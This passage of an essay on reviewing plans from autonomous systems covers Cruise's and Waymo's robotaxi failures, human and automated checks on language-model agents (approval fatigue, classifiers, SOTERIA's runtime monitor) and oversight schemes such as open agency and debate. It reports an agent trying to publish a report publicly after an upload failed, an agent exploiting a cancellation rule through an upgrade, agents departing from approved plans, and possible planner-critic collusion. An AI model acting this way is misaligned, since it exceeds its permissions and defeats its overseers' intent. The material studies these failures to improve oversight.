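A month after the accident, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the remedy as an update to the part of the software that detects collisions and chooses the response. With the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. The update therefore fixes the known counterexample, but how the software would handle a different collision that its sensors misread remains unknown. Cruise had ceased operations by January 2025, when the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed its investigation. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) notes that none of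 Cruise's driving software was still in use on public roads.

Regulators had difficulty reviewing the accident because Cruise did not tell them about the dragging, though more than 100 of its employees knew about it by the next morning. Cruise's representatives planned to play a video and wait for questions, but a poor internet connection interrupted the video in several meetings. San Francisco officials, who saw it without interruption, noticed the car's second movement and asked about it. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had not disclosed that movement.

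### What a clean record can show

Cruise estimated that the same defect could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. According to Luu's notes, the accident was the first in more than 5 million miles of driving to injure a pedestrian.

If each of *n* independent trials fails with probability *p*, the chance that all of them succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the largest *p* for which this chance is at least 5%. For large *n*, this bound is close to 3/n, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. If each mile counts as a trial, 5 million miles without a failure give a bound of 3/5,000,000, or about one failure per 1.7 million miles. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10 million miles would take 30 million miles without a failure, and showing that it is below one in 100 million would take 300 million.

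Ordinary driving can fail to reveal a rare failure, just as random testing can. If the defect causes one collision per 10 million miles on average, there is a 61% chance that 5 million miles of driving will include none.

Cruise's chief executive called the accident an "extremely rare event" and kept the fleet running. Koopman objects that a rare event can still pose an unacceptable risk if the harm is severe. Rare failures also add up. Suppose a car's software has 200 defects, each of which causes a serious collision once in 100 million miles. Together they would cause one every 500,000 miles, or about ten in 5 million miles. Each of those ten could truthfully be called extremely rare, and most would be of a kind that nobody had seen before.

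Tests can also indicate how incomplete a list of situations is. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next case will be of an unseen kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of cases. Suppose a company has recorded 1,000 unusual events on the road and sorted them into kinds, 40 of which have come up only once. The estimate is 40/1,000, or 4%, so about four of the next 100 unusual events should be of new kinds.

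This works because 40 of the 1,000 events have no other event of the same kind among the remaining 999, so each of those 40 would have been new if it had come last. The calculation has to divide by the number of events. Dividing by the number of kinds would give 40/120, or 33%, the share of kinds that have come up only once.

The estimate does not measure how harmful the new kinds of events will be, and it depends on how people classify the events. If a company had classified the Cruise accident as a side collision, as the car's software did, the accident would not have counted as a new kind.

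Both calculations assume that future cases will resemble past ones. A software update or a move to a new city can make past miles driven less relevant. The 3/n bound also assumes that a failure in one trial does not make failures in others more likely, which does not hold when many cars need the same help at the same time.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars were already designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. In some cases, a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it can safely go, and waits for the answer.

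Waymo (2026) described what happened in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some signals were dark from about noon, but for hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 pm, Waymo began to bring some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above normal and the answers slowed. Some cars stood waiting at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and began to park its cars or call them back to their depots.

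A reviewer looking at the operation at 4 pm would have seen the plan working. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published a few days after the outage, describes the confirmation rule as a precaution from the company's early deployment that had worked in smaller outages. It also reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

According to the filing, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a case where the car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car ended up driving on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it.

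Waymo says that dark signals did not cause all 1,593 stops, and that some resulted from congestion, erratic driving by other people, or ordinary traffic. It also says that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car had needed help. Dividing the stops by the 7,000 crossings therefore does not give a failure rate for dark signals. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that, three weeks before the filing, Waymo had declined to give the commission the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets.

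City agencies described the effects at a hearing held by San Francisco's supervisors on 2 March 2026. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. SFCTA counted at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. It also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which does not match the filing's 829 cars. SFCTA probably counted stops as cars.

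Emergency staff had a hotline for reaching Waymo. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed the hotline. The surge that left cars blocking streets therefore also made it harder to reach the people who could have helped to clear them.

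### How a safe stop becomes a traffic jam

Waymo declined to tell the hearing its ratio of remote operators to cars, so this example uses invented numbers. A company has 600 cars on the road and ten operators, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car drives for two hours between requests, so the fleet sends about five a minute. Operators start on each request immediately, and only two or three cars are waiting for an answer at any time.

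During a blackout, each car reaches a confusing intersection after every ten minutes of driving. The fleet at first sends 60 requests a minute, three times as many as the operators can answer, and after ten minutes about 250 cars are waiting. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the line grows more slowly as more cars stop. It levels off when 200 cars are still moving, because they send only the 20 requests a minute that the operators can handle. The other 400 cars are stopped in the street, each waiting 20 minutes for an answer that takes an operator 30 seconds to give.

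| Situation | Driving time between requests | Answers per minute | Cars stopped | Time stopped per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary day | 120 minutes | up to 20 | 2 or 3 | 30 seconds |
| blackout | 10 minutes | 20 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| blackout, each answer takes a minute | 10 minutes | 10 | 500 | 50 minutes |
| blackout, twice as many operators | 10 minutes | 40 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| blackout, cars send a quarter as many requests | 40 minutes | up to 20 | 7 or 8 | about 30 seconds |

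The third row matters because operators are likely to need more time when the streets are in disorder. Stopped cars also create new obstacles for cars that are still moving. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith observes that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so operators might have had to free particular cars first. Smith also speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have made delays grow faster than the shortage of operators alone would explain.

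Checking one car would not reveal any of this. Waiting half a minute for confirmation is a safe response to a dark signal, and the car behaves correctly at every step. A company could test 3,000 crossings one at a time without a failure, conclude that the failure rate is below 0.1%, and still have no evidence about the risk of a jam. How long a car waits depends on how many others are waiting, which the car's own policy does not account for. The reviewer therefore has to check the cars, the operators and the streets as one system.

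Waiting is also more harmful at an intersection, where a stopped car may block a fire engine, than on Mars, where a rover is in nobody's way. Koopman, quoted in Fortune, called the blackout an "operational management failure" and said that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. Koopman also asked what would have happened in an earthquake. Smith points out that the cars could not have received any remote help if an earthquake or a power cut had also taken down the wireless networks.

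After the Cruise accident, Koopman advised that cars wait for a person, and Waymo's cars did wait. The advice is still sound for collisions, which are rare and seldom involve many cars at once, so an operator will usually be free. It works badly in a blackout, when hundreds of cars can need the same few operators. Companies that have people approve the actions of software agents may have the same problem when many requests arrive at once.

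### Waymo's repairs and the rest of 2026

Waymo's main fix reduces the number of requests to remote assistance. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more information about why the signals are dark. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a Waymo manager who told the March hearing that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark signals. In the invented example, cutting requests by three quarters works far better than doubling the number of operators.

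The repair also removes a safeguard. For example, if operators used to stop one unsafe crossing in every 500 requests, cars that cross without confirmation will make one unsafe crossing for every 500 requests they no longer send. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often operators told a car to wait and how much the new information about the outage improves the car's judgement.

Waymo also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that its staff can act sooner. The alert works even if nobody has identified the cause of the outage. In the example, if the company reduced the fleet from 600 cars to 150 when the blackout began, the operators could answer every request promptly. But the alert would not help if cars got stuck without sending such requests, and the regional marker would help only in a blackout.

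Cars did get stuck for other reasons later in the year. On the evening of 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars were stranded in traffic as crowds left a fireworks display near the Golden Gate Bridge (The Machine Record, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*). Some of them lost power and had to wait for tow trucks. A long jam drains the batteries of many electric cars at once, much as the blackout had used up the operators' time. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that one car drove over a lit firework and caught fire. In November, several Waymo cars stalled when heavy rain flooded San Francisco streets (Slashdot, *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded*, 2026).

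By August, Waymo was deploying cars in 15 US cities. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars kept meeting situations for which they had "no script". The Good–Turing estimate would lead us to expect this. A larger fleet meets more unusual events, and therefore more new kinds of event, even if the chance that an unusual event is of a new kind stays the same or falls slowly.

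In November 2026, California regulators banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after a series of incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a moving police roadblock. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company then suspended freeway driving nationwide and recalled its software because of problems with closed freeway lanes and with intersections where people direct traffic. Police had directed traffic at some of the dark intersections during the December blackout. A car that treats such an intersection as a four-way stop can be wrong even if it never has to wait for an operator.

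## Plans written by language-model agents

A robotaxi company can test its driving software for months before releasing it. A language-model agent, by contrast, often writes a new plan for each request, and the reviewer may be a customer who glances at the plan just before it runs.

A language-model agent has a set of tools, which are operations such as searching for flights, editing a file or making a payment. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe the basic loop, in which the model chooses a step, calls a tool to carry it out, and uses the result to choose the next step. Ordinary software around the model passes its calls to the tools and can hold some of them back until a person approves.

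The plan a user sees is usually a short list of steps, partly because nobody knows in advance what the tools will return. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants Monday's forecast for Paris and Nice, and Tuesday's for Nice as well, all for next week. The paper's planner tracks which kinds of information are available, but not their values. One city lookup and one date lookup therefore meet the requirements of all three forecasts, and the plan has five actions. Carrying it out takes seven calls, because Nice needs its own coordinates and Tuesday needs its own date. The model adds the two missing calls during execution.

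Some steps that an agent adds to its plan can do harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that had to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, and an automatic check stopped it. "Upload the report" is a plan with one step and no branches. The agent's policy also included what it would do if the upload failed, which a reviewer could not have learned from the plan.

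### People who trust flawed plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well ordinary users review such plans. Its 248 participants worked with a GPT-3.5-turbo agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying off a credit card or booking a flight. Half the participants could edit the agent's plans before they ran. Independently of this, half could supervise the execution by approving each action, asking for a different one or specifying it themselves. This produced four groups of 60 to 64 people.

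Three of the six plans were sound and three had flaws. In one task, the user wanted two currency transactions, but the plan put both into a single step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it left one transaction out.

The participants who could not edit all saw the same six plans. On average, 87% of them trusted a flawed plan to produce the correct outcome, the same share as for a sound plan, so their trust was almost useless for telling the two apart. The flawed plans were for the three tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskiest, so a sense of risk did not make up for the difficulty of spotting the flaws. He and colleagues suspect that the plans' clear, logical structure made them look trustworthy.

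Editing raised the quality of the currency plan from 2.0 to about 2.4 on a five-point scale, and 10% to 13% of the editors completed both transactions, compared with none of those who could not edit. But editing also lowered the average quality of each sound plan from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8.

Supervising the execution clearly helped in one task, a trip to Japan, where it raised the success rate from about 5% to 22%. The plan for that task was sound, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that did not fit the request. In the other tasks, supervision made no significant difference to how often the outcome was correct. Of 717 runs that started from a sound plan, 235 still ended wrongly, mostly because the agent filled in a wrong value or failed to produce a valid action.

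GPT-3.5-turbo is far weaker than current models, so these error rates are out of date. The finding about trust depends less on the model, since better-written plans are unlikely to make the remaining flaws easier to see.

### Approving one action at a time

A user can also review each action just before it happens. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people who have seen many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

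According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. They evidently consider plans more worth disputing. Neither rate shows whether users reject the right commands or plans, because most commands are probably harmless and a user may reject a sound plan just to get something different.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and replaced one approval request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. Like Waymo's remote operators during the blackout, the testers had more requests than they could properly consider.

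Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code, and Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default. Still, developers who caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers would miss more than half of them. The classifier is also limited because it checks calls one step at a time. If it blocks three calls in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This leaves the most troublesome sessions to human review, which did much worse than the classifier in the experiment.

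### Reviewing the rules instead of the plan

People may do better if they state what a plan has to achieve and leave the checking to a program. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) divides the work this way. A user describes a task, and a language model drafts a plan. The system also extracts rules from the description and shows them in plain language for the user to confirm or correct. The user sets how strictly each rule applies with a slider. A model checker, a program that examines every state the plan passes through, then reports any broken rules. If there are any, the language model tries again, up to three attempts in all.

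One test task was a version of the fox, goose and grain puzzle. A counsellor must escort three family members to another room one at a time, without leaving either of two quarrelling pairs alone together.

Twelve people tried the full system, two versions with a feature missing, and a plain language model. They found the full system more useful than any of the others. They were also more satisfied with it, and rated its plans higher, than with the plain model or the version that did not let them correct the rules. Five of them gave up on the version without corrections after one or two attempts because they could see that its rules were wrong. These are all opinions, and the study did not measure whether the plans were correct more often.

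A user who confirms a rule in plain language cannot be sure that the program checks that rule. VeriPlan translates rules into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. One of its templates turns "There is a dinner party on Wednesday 6:00PM" into a formula that requires a dinner party at or after 6 pm on Wednesday. A plan that holds the party on Thursday satisfies this formula, and the user would not notice the error because the sentence on the screen is correct.

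### Plans that agents do not follow

All these reviewers look at the plan or at single actions. A sound plan is of limited use if the agent departs from it, and usually nothing forces the agent to follow it.

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that repairs software, across four language models. SWE-agent's standard instructions contain a plan with four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. The researchers compared this plan with seven alternatives, in which they removed the plan or single phases, added phases, changed the order, or repeated the plan to the model every five steps.

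The compliance score is the cube root of the product of three fractions. These measure what share of the planned phases the agent carried out, what share came in the right order, and how far the agent avoided adding other phases. An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits the patch without any tests scores 1/2, 1/2 and 1, so its compliance is the cube root of 1/4, or 0.63.

Compliance varied by model. Devstral-small went through the phases in order but added steps of its own, while GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug. Runs that solved the problem had followed the plan more closely on average. Removing the plan lowered the success rate, while frequent reminders reduced violations and raised the success rate. These results suggest that the link between compliance and success doesn't arise only because easy problems are easier both to solve and to tackle in the planned order.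 On a harder set of problems, compliance was 13% lower on average.

Agents performed worse with a poor plan than with no plan. Even sensible additions to a plan could reduce success if they did not suit the model's usual way of working. A reviewer's apparent improvements to a plan may therefore make the agent perform worse.

An agent can complete a task despite making invalid tool calls along the way. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked every tool call in a run for validity. A call is invalid if, for example, the tool does not exist, the inputs have the wrong form, or the call relies on information the agent does not have yet. On 200 tasks from one benchmark, an agent using GPT-5.4 and an unchecked plan succeeded 94% of the time, but only 47% of its runs were free of invalid calls. At least 47% of runs therefore succeeded despite containing an invalid call.

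When a second model-based program checked the plan first, 94% of runs had no invalid calls. Recovering from an error is good enough when an agent is looking up a weather forecast, but less reassuring when it has already charged a customer's card and then finds that the next call is impossible.

### A cancellation plan with a missing check

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's plan before the agent starts and its tool calls while it runs. The agent writes the plan in a small programming language, as a set of states, which are stages of the task, and transitions between them. Each transition makes at most one tool call. Where the plan branches, every transition has a guard, a condition on the results so far that must be true before the agent can take it. The plan ends either in a state where the task is complete or in one where the agent stops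 because it cannot safely go on.

The verifier needs tool contracts and policy specifications. A tool contract describes the inputs a tool accepts and the kind of output it returns. A policy specification states the rules of the business, such as an airline's conditions for cancelling a booking.

In the paper's main example, a customer wants to cancel a reservation. Under two of the airline's rules, the agent must first check that the customer has not flown any of the flights, and the booking must be no more than 24 hours old. (The full policy has exceptions, such as for business-class tickets.) The agent plans to look up the reservation, calculate how many hours ago the customer booked it, and then cancel it if the answer is 24 or less and refuse otherwise.

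The plan omits the first rule, so a customer could book in the morning, fly at noon and cancel the same evening. A reader can easily miss the omission because every line in the plan is reasonable.

The verifier carries forward a formula that describes everything that could be true at each state, so one calculation covers all bookings up to 24 hours old and another covers all older ones. It also records the order, inputs and output of every relevant call on the path. Wherever the plan ends, each cancellation in the record must come after a check of the same reservation that found no flights had been flown.

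| Hours since booking | Calls on this path | Rule about flown flights |
|---|---|---|
| 24 or less | look up, calculate hours, cancel | broken: a cancellation without a check |
| more than 24 | look up, calculate hours | kept: no cancellation |

The verifier rejects the plan before the agent calls any tool, and identifies the rule it violates. The language model then rewrites the plan, with up to eight retries. In the corrected version, the agent checks whether any flights have already been flown right after looking up the reservation.

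The records also include the source of each value. The airline requires refund amounts to depend on reservation data, so a plan that lets the model make up the amount also fails.

### Does every result have a branch?

SOTERIA also tests for branches that the plan has left out. Suppose the guards in a state are g₁ to gₙ, and Σ is the formula for everything that could be true when the agent gets there. The verifier has to prove

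Σ ⇒ g₁ ∨ g₂ ∨ … ∨ gₙ

which means that at least one guard is true whatever the tools have returned. In the cancellation plan, the guards are "24 hours or less" and "more than 24 hours", which cover every number. If the agent had written "less than 24" and "more than 24", a booking exactly 24 hours old would have no branch, and the verifier would reject the plan.

In most of the earlier cases, people had to judge whether a list of branches was complete. Here a program proves that it is, but only for results that the tool contracts allow. Suppose a contract lists three cabin classes and a plan passes verification because it has a branch for each. If the airline later introduces a fourth class, the verified plan has no branch for it. A vaguer contract would be safer here. If it specifies only that the tool returns some text, three branches can't cover every possible text, so the verifier requires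 an "otherwise" branch.

The test also shows only that each result has a branch, not that the branch is correct. If the booking system records times in the wrong time zone, a reservation made 28 hours ago may appear to be 20 hours old. The agent then cancels it, even though the plan passed every check. The same problem occurs in the widget robot example when a flaw leaves no blemish.

A tool that returns nothing is like the robot's missing reading, and SOTERIA handles this outside the plan. If a call fails, for example because the network is down, the software reports the error to the model, which can try again. If a tool returns something that violates its contract, the run stops because the proof about the plan no longer applies.

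A plan can leave some decisions to the language model, such as choosing a flight that has enough seats. The verifier assumes that the chosen flight has enough seats, and the software checks this after the model chooses. Whether the flight suits the customer is still up to the model. The verifier also rejects plans that return to an earlier state, so the agent cannot write a strong cyclic plan that repeats a step until it works.

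### Blocking calls while the agent works

The proof covers only runs that follow the plan, and SOTERIA's usual mode lets the agent depart from it. The agent is given the remaining steps as a flowchart, which shrinks as results rule out branches. If a customer who is cancelling one reservation asks about another, for example, the agent can look it up even though the plan does not mention it. A strict mode blocks every call that the plan does not allow at that point, including this harmless lookup.

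In the usual mode, a runtime monitor enforces the rules. Before each call, it adds the call to the record of the agent's actions and tests whether the longer record would break a rule. If the agent tries to cancel without checking for flown flights, the monitor blocks the call and reports which check is missing. The agent can then make the check and cancel if the result allows it. The monitor is similar to the shields proposed for aircraft, but it uses no model of what will happen next.

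Some rules require a later action. In one set of tasks, an agent that writes a file must then read it back to confirm the contents. No single call breaks this rule, so a monitor that only blocks calls cannot enforce it. The plan verifier can enforce it by requiring a later read on every path where the agent writes a file. The monitor checks at the end of the task whether the agent has skipped any such required action.

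### What the tests found

He, Desai and colleagues tested SOTERIA with four language models on 207 tasks: 50 in airline customer service, 114 in retail, and 43 long tasks, such as editing documents and managing files, from the Toolathlon benchmark. They counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. They compared SOTERIA with three existing guardrail systems and with no guardrail, using the same models. The table gives the results for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6.

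| Tasks | Completed, no guardrail | Success, no guardrail | Success, best alternative | Success, SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

With SOTERIA, none of the four models broke a specification on any task. Without a guardrail, Opus broke specifications 11 times on the airline tasks, 17 times on the retail tasks and 34 times on Toolathlon.

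The monitor blocks calls by testing the same specifications that the researchers used to count violations, so a monitor that works will produce a count at or near zero. The count of zero shows that the monitor worked with four different models, but it is not evidence that the specifications cover everything the airline cares about.

The large gain in retail came partly from getting the agent to act. Without a plan, Opus made the required change in only 57% of the retail tasks that needed one, and in 23 tasks it passed the customer to a human. In one case it gathered everything it needed for an exchange in 11 calls and then handed the customer over, whereas with SOTERIA's plan it completed the exchange in the same number of calls. The agent was using a sensible fallback, asking a human, where the policy already contained the answer.

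Opus and Claude Haiku 4.5 both completed fewer of the long tasks with SOTERIA than without a guardrail. Opus's completion rate fell from 30.2% to 18.6%, but it broke rules in most of the tasks it completed without a guardrail.

The main figures come from a single attempt at each task. In a smaller test, the researchers ran GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks five times and allowed only three retries for planning. SOTERIA's average success rate was 50.8%, against 48.0% for the best alternative, a difference that could be due to chance. SOTERIA broke no rules, while the alternative broke rules in about 9% of tasks.

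To find out which parts of the system mattered, the researchers added them one at a time on the airline tasks.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plan without verification | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| verification added | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| sub-plans added | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| runtime monitor added | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

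Verifying the plans removed only three violations for each model. Some plans never passed verification within the allowed attempts, and an agent could ignore a plan that had passed. The monitor removed all the remaining violations. A reviewer who approved only the plans, even with a formal proof, would have had little assurance about how these agents would act.

Sub-plans made verification much more likely to succeed. A sub-plan covers one standard procedure, such as cancelling or refunding, and the verifier checks it in advance. A larger plan can then use the sub-plan like a tool, and the verifier relies on the sub-plan's contract instead of checking its steps again. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini, the agent produced verified plans in 38 of 60 attempts without sub-plans and in 65 of 68 with them. The median plan shrank from 11 states to 8. The agent often had to redesign a plan that broke a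 rule when it worked without sub-plans, whereas most of its errors with sub-plans were mistakes in using the planning language, which are easier to correct.

The agent writes a new plan at every turn of a conversation, which makes SOTERIA expensive for customer service. An airline task with Opus cost about 80 cents, compared with 32 cents without a guardrail. The agent needed only one plan for each of the long tasks and wasted fewer steps, so their cost fell from 97 cents to 43.

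### Who checks the specifications

Someone still has to write the rules. A language model drafted them from the policy documents, and the researchers then went through each policy clause by clause. This took a few hours per domain and produced 24 specifications for the airline, 33 for retail and 41 for Toolathlon.

While auditing the test results, the researchers corrected some specifications that misstated the policy and added others that were missing. An airline that used the first version would have had proofs and a working monitor for the wrong rules. Specifications for a new domain might contain errors that nobody has had the chance to find this way.

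Only rules about tool calls can go on the list. If an agent promises a customer a refund in conversation and never issues it, the monitor has no tool call to block.

Rules can also be correct for each call and still allow a sequence of calls that defeats the policy's purpose. In one airline task without a guardrail, the agent upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, since business-class tickets qualify for cancellation. He, Desai and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy does not permit, though the benchmark gave the agent full credit. SOTERIA would have blocked this cancellation because the agent had not checked whether any of the flights had already been flown. But the published specifications seem to allow the same workaround if the agent makes that check and looks up the reservation again after the upgrade. The new lookup would show a business-class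 ticket, and the verifier would approve the plan.

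## Proposals for reviewing plans from planners more capable than their reviewers

SOTERIA's developers could correct its specifications because they understood airline bookings at least as well as the agent did. When a planner understands the task better than its reviewers do, they may not be able to name the events the plan should allow for, let alone judge how it responds to them. Researchers have made three main proposals for this case. Under the open agency model, people approve a small part of the plan at a time. In a debate, two AI systems argue over one branch, chosen so that the result holds for the whole plan. Safeguarded AI requires a proof that covers every branch a world model allows.

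### Approving a plan in increments

In a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Drexler contrasted two ways of using very capable AI. A single agent could form its own plans, possibly in secret, and carry them out. In an "open agency", separate systems do these jobs. People state a goal, generative models write many alternative plans, and other models criticise and compare them. People then choose a plan, and task-specific agents carry it out in small steps, within a budget and a deadline. Independent monitors report the results, and people revise the plan. The arrangement is meant for projects like building a factory or developing a drug, and is too slow for driving a car.

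A plan with 20 stages can have billions of branches, but a reviewer who approves one stage at a time makes only 20 decisions. If something happens that nobody listed, the next proposal can take it into account. Perseverance's team already works this way from one plan to the next.

The method assumes that the project can wait for the next approval and that a safe option will still be available at that point. A series of approvals, each sensible on its own, can undermine the second assumption. Suppose an AI system manages a town's water, which comes from a new treatment plant. If the plant fails, the town can use a pipe from a neighbouring town, an old plant that takes a day to restart, or a tank that holds 20 days of water. Over a year, the system proposes three ways to save money.

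| Approved so far | Reason for the latest approval | Restart time of old plant | Water in tank | Days without water in a long failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | 1 day | 20 days | 0 |
| give up the pipe | the old plant can restart in a day | 1 day | 20 days | 0 |
| lay off the old plant's crew | the tank lasts longer than a restart takes | 15 days | 20 days | 0 |
| keep less water in the tank | the new plant has never been down for more than two days | 15 days | 5 days | 10 |

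Every reason in the table is true. Monitoring gives no warning, because the taps run normally until the new plant fails, and by then it is too late to fill the tank. Changing the order would not help. The town could safely have lowered the tank while the old plant still had its crew, but then laying off the crew would have been the dangerous step.

A reviewer could prevent this with a rule that the tank must always last longer than a restart takes. The rule would work like the safe regions for ACAS X, where checking each step is enough to protect the whole sequence. But someone has to know the rule, which is obvious here because the town has only three backups. Reviewers who barely understand a project may not realise which supplier, skill or legal right they will need later.

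### Objections to open agencies

A reader replying to Drexler's post pointed out that people contribute little information by choosing among finished plans. Picking one of four billion proposals conveys about 32 bits, while a plan for an advanced task may be several kilobytes long. The model that writes the plans therefore determines almost everything in them, including what happens on branches the reviewers never considered. The reader suggested having people compare drafts in pairs instead, since each comparison adds another bit. The arithmetic is right, but it omits the information people convey when they set the goal and explain why they reject a plan.

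Another reader thought the comparison with single agents was unfair, because people could also give a single agent budgets and deadlines and make it write out its plans. A system of well-behaved parts can also behave badly as a whole, as corporations sometimes do. Because a written plan can be deceptive, this reader wanted researchers to examine the internal workings of the model that produced it as well as the plan.

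Drexler's post partly anticipates these points. A plan has to be clear enough for other systems to carry out, and reviewers can reject one that is poorly explained. This is a good defence against obscure plans, but reviewers also need good critics to catch a plan whose explanation is clear but misleading. Drexler stresses that dividing the roles does not require weaker systems, so a critic can be as capable as the planner.

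However, a capable critic might collude with the planner against the people who rely on both. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that such collusion is fragile and easy to disrupt. He also acknowledges that dividing AI into separate services reduces the problem of controlling it without solving it.

### Debate over a single path

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems to compete for a human judge's approval. Two systems receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. The judge then picks a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

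For an agent that acts in the world, Irving and colleagues suggest a separate debate about each action. Debate can also test a whole plan. A defender claims that the plan is good. At each point, a critic picks the event it considers most damaging, and the defender says what the agent would do next. The judge sees only the resulting path.

Suppose an AI system has to deliver vaccine to a remote clinic, and the defender claims it can get the vaccine there in usable condition whatever happens. The critic chooses a first event, the defender chooses an action, and the critic chooses a second event.

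| First event | Action | Nothing else happens | Cooling fails | Driver falls ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| road open | drive | usable | usable | usable |
| road open | wait | usable | spoiled | usable |
| road flooded | take a boat | usable | usable | spoiled |
| road flooded | wait | usable | spoiled | usable |
| bridge closed | take a detour | usable | usable | usable |
| bridge closed | wait | usable | spoiled | usable |

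The critic works backwards through the 18 possible endings. If the road is open or the bridge is closed, the defender has an action that succeeds whatever happens next. After a flood, the defender has no such action, so the critic starts with the flood. If the defender takes the boat, the critic has the driver fall ill. If the defender waits, the critic has the cooling fail. In both cases, the judge sees a three-step path that ends with spoiled vaccine.

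If the planner sends a second person who can steer the boat, the boat works whatever happens, so the defender has a winning reply to each of the critic's openings. If both sides play perfectly, one path is therefore enough to show whether the claim is true of the whole tree. If the plan has already fixed every action, the defender reads them out, and the debate becomes a search for a counterexample.

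### Why perfect play reaches PSPACE

The defender claims that for every first event there is an action that works for every second event. More turns add alternations between "for every" and "there is". Irving and colleagues show that a fixed number of turns reaches a fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. The judge needs only enough time to check one ending.

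One direction of the proof is simple because a computer can work out who wins by exploring the tree one path at a time, keeping only the current path in memory. The other direction works because debaters can shorten a long computation by repeatedly cutting it in half.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the halving with counting primes. Suppose the defender claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The critic asks how many are in the lower half. If the defender truthfully says 15, it has committed to 11 in the upper half, which has only 10, so the critic challenges the upper half. After about seven halvings, a single number is left, perhaps 91. The defender has to call it prime, and the judge can check that 91 is 7 × 13.

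The same method works for policies that loop. The earlier example of such a policy could run for 1.1 quadrillion steps before failing. A critic who says it fails describes the situation halfway through the run, and the defender chooses which half to dispute. After 50 rounds, they are arguing about a single step, which the judge can check against the world model.

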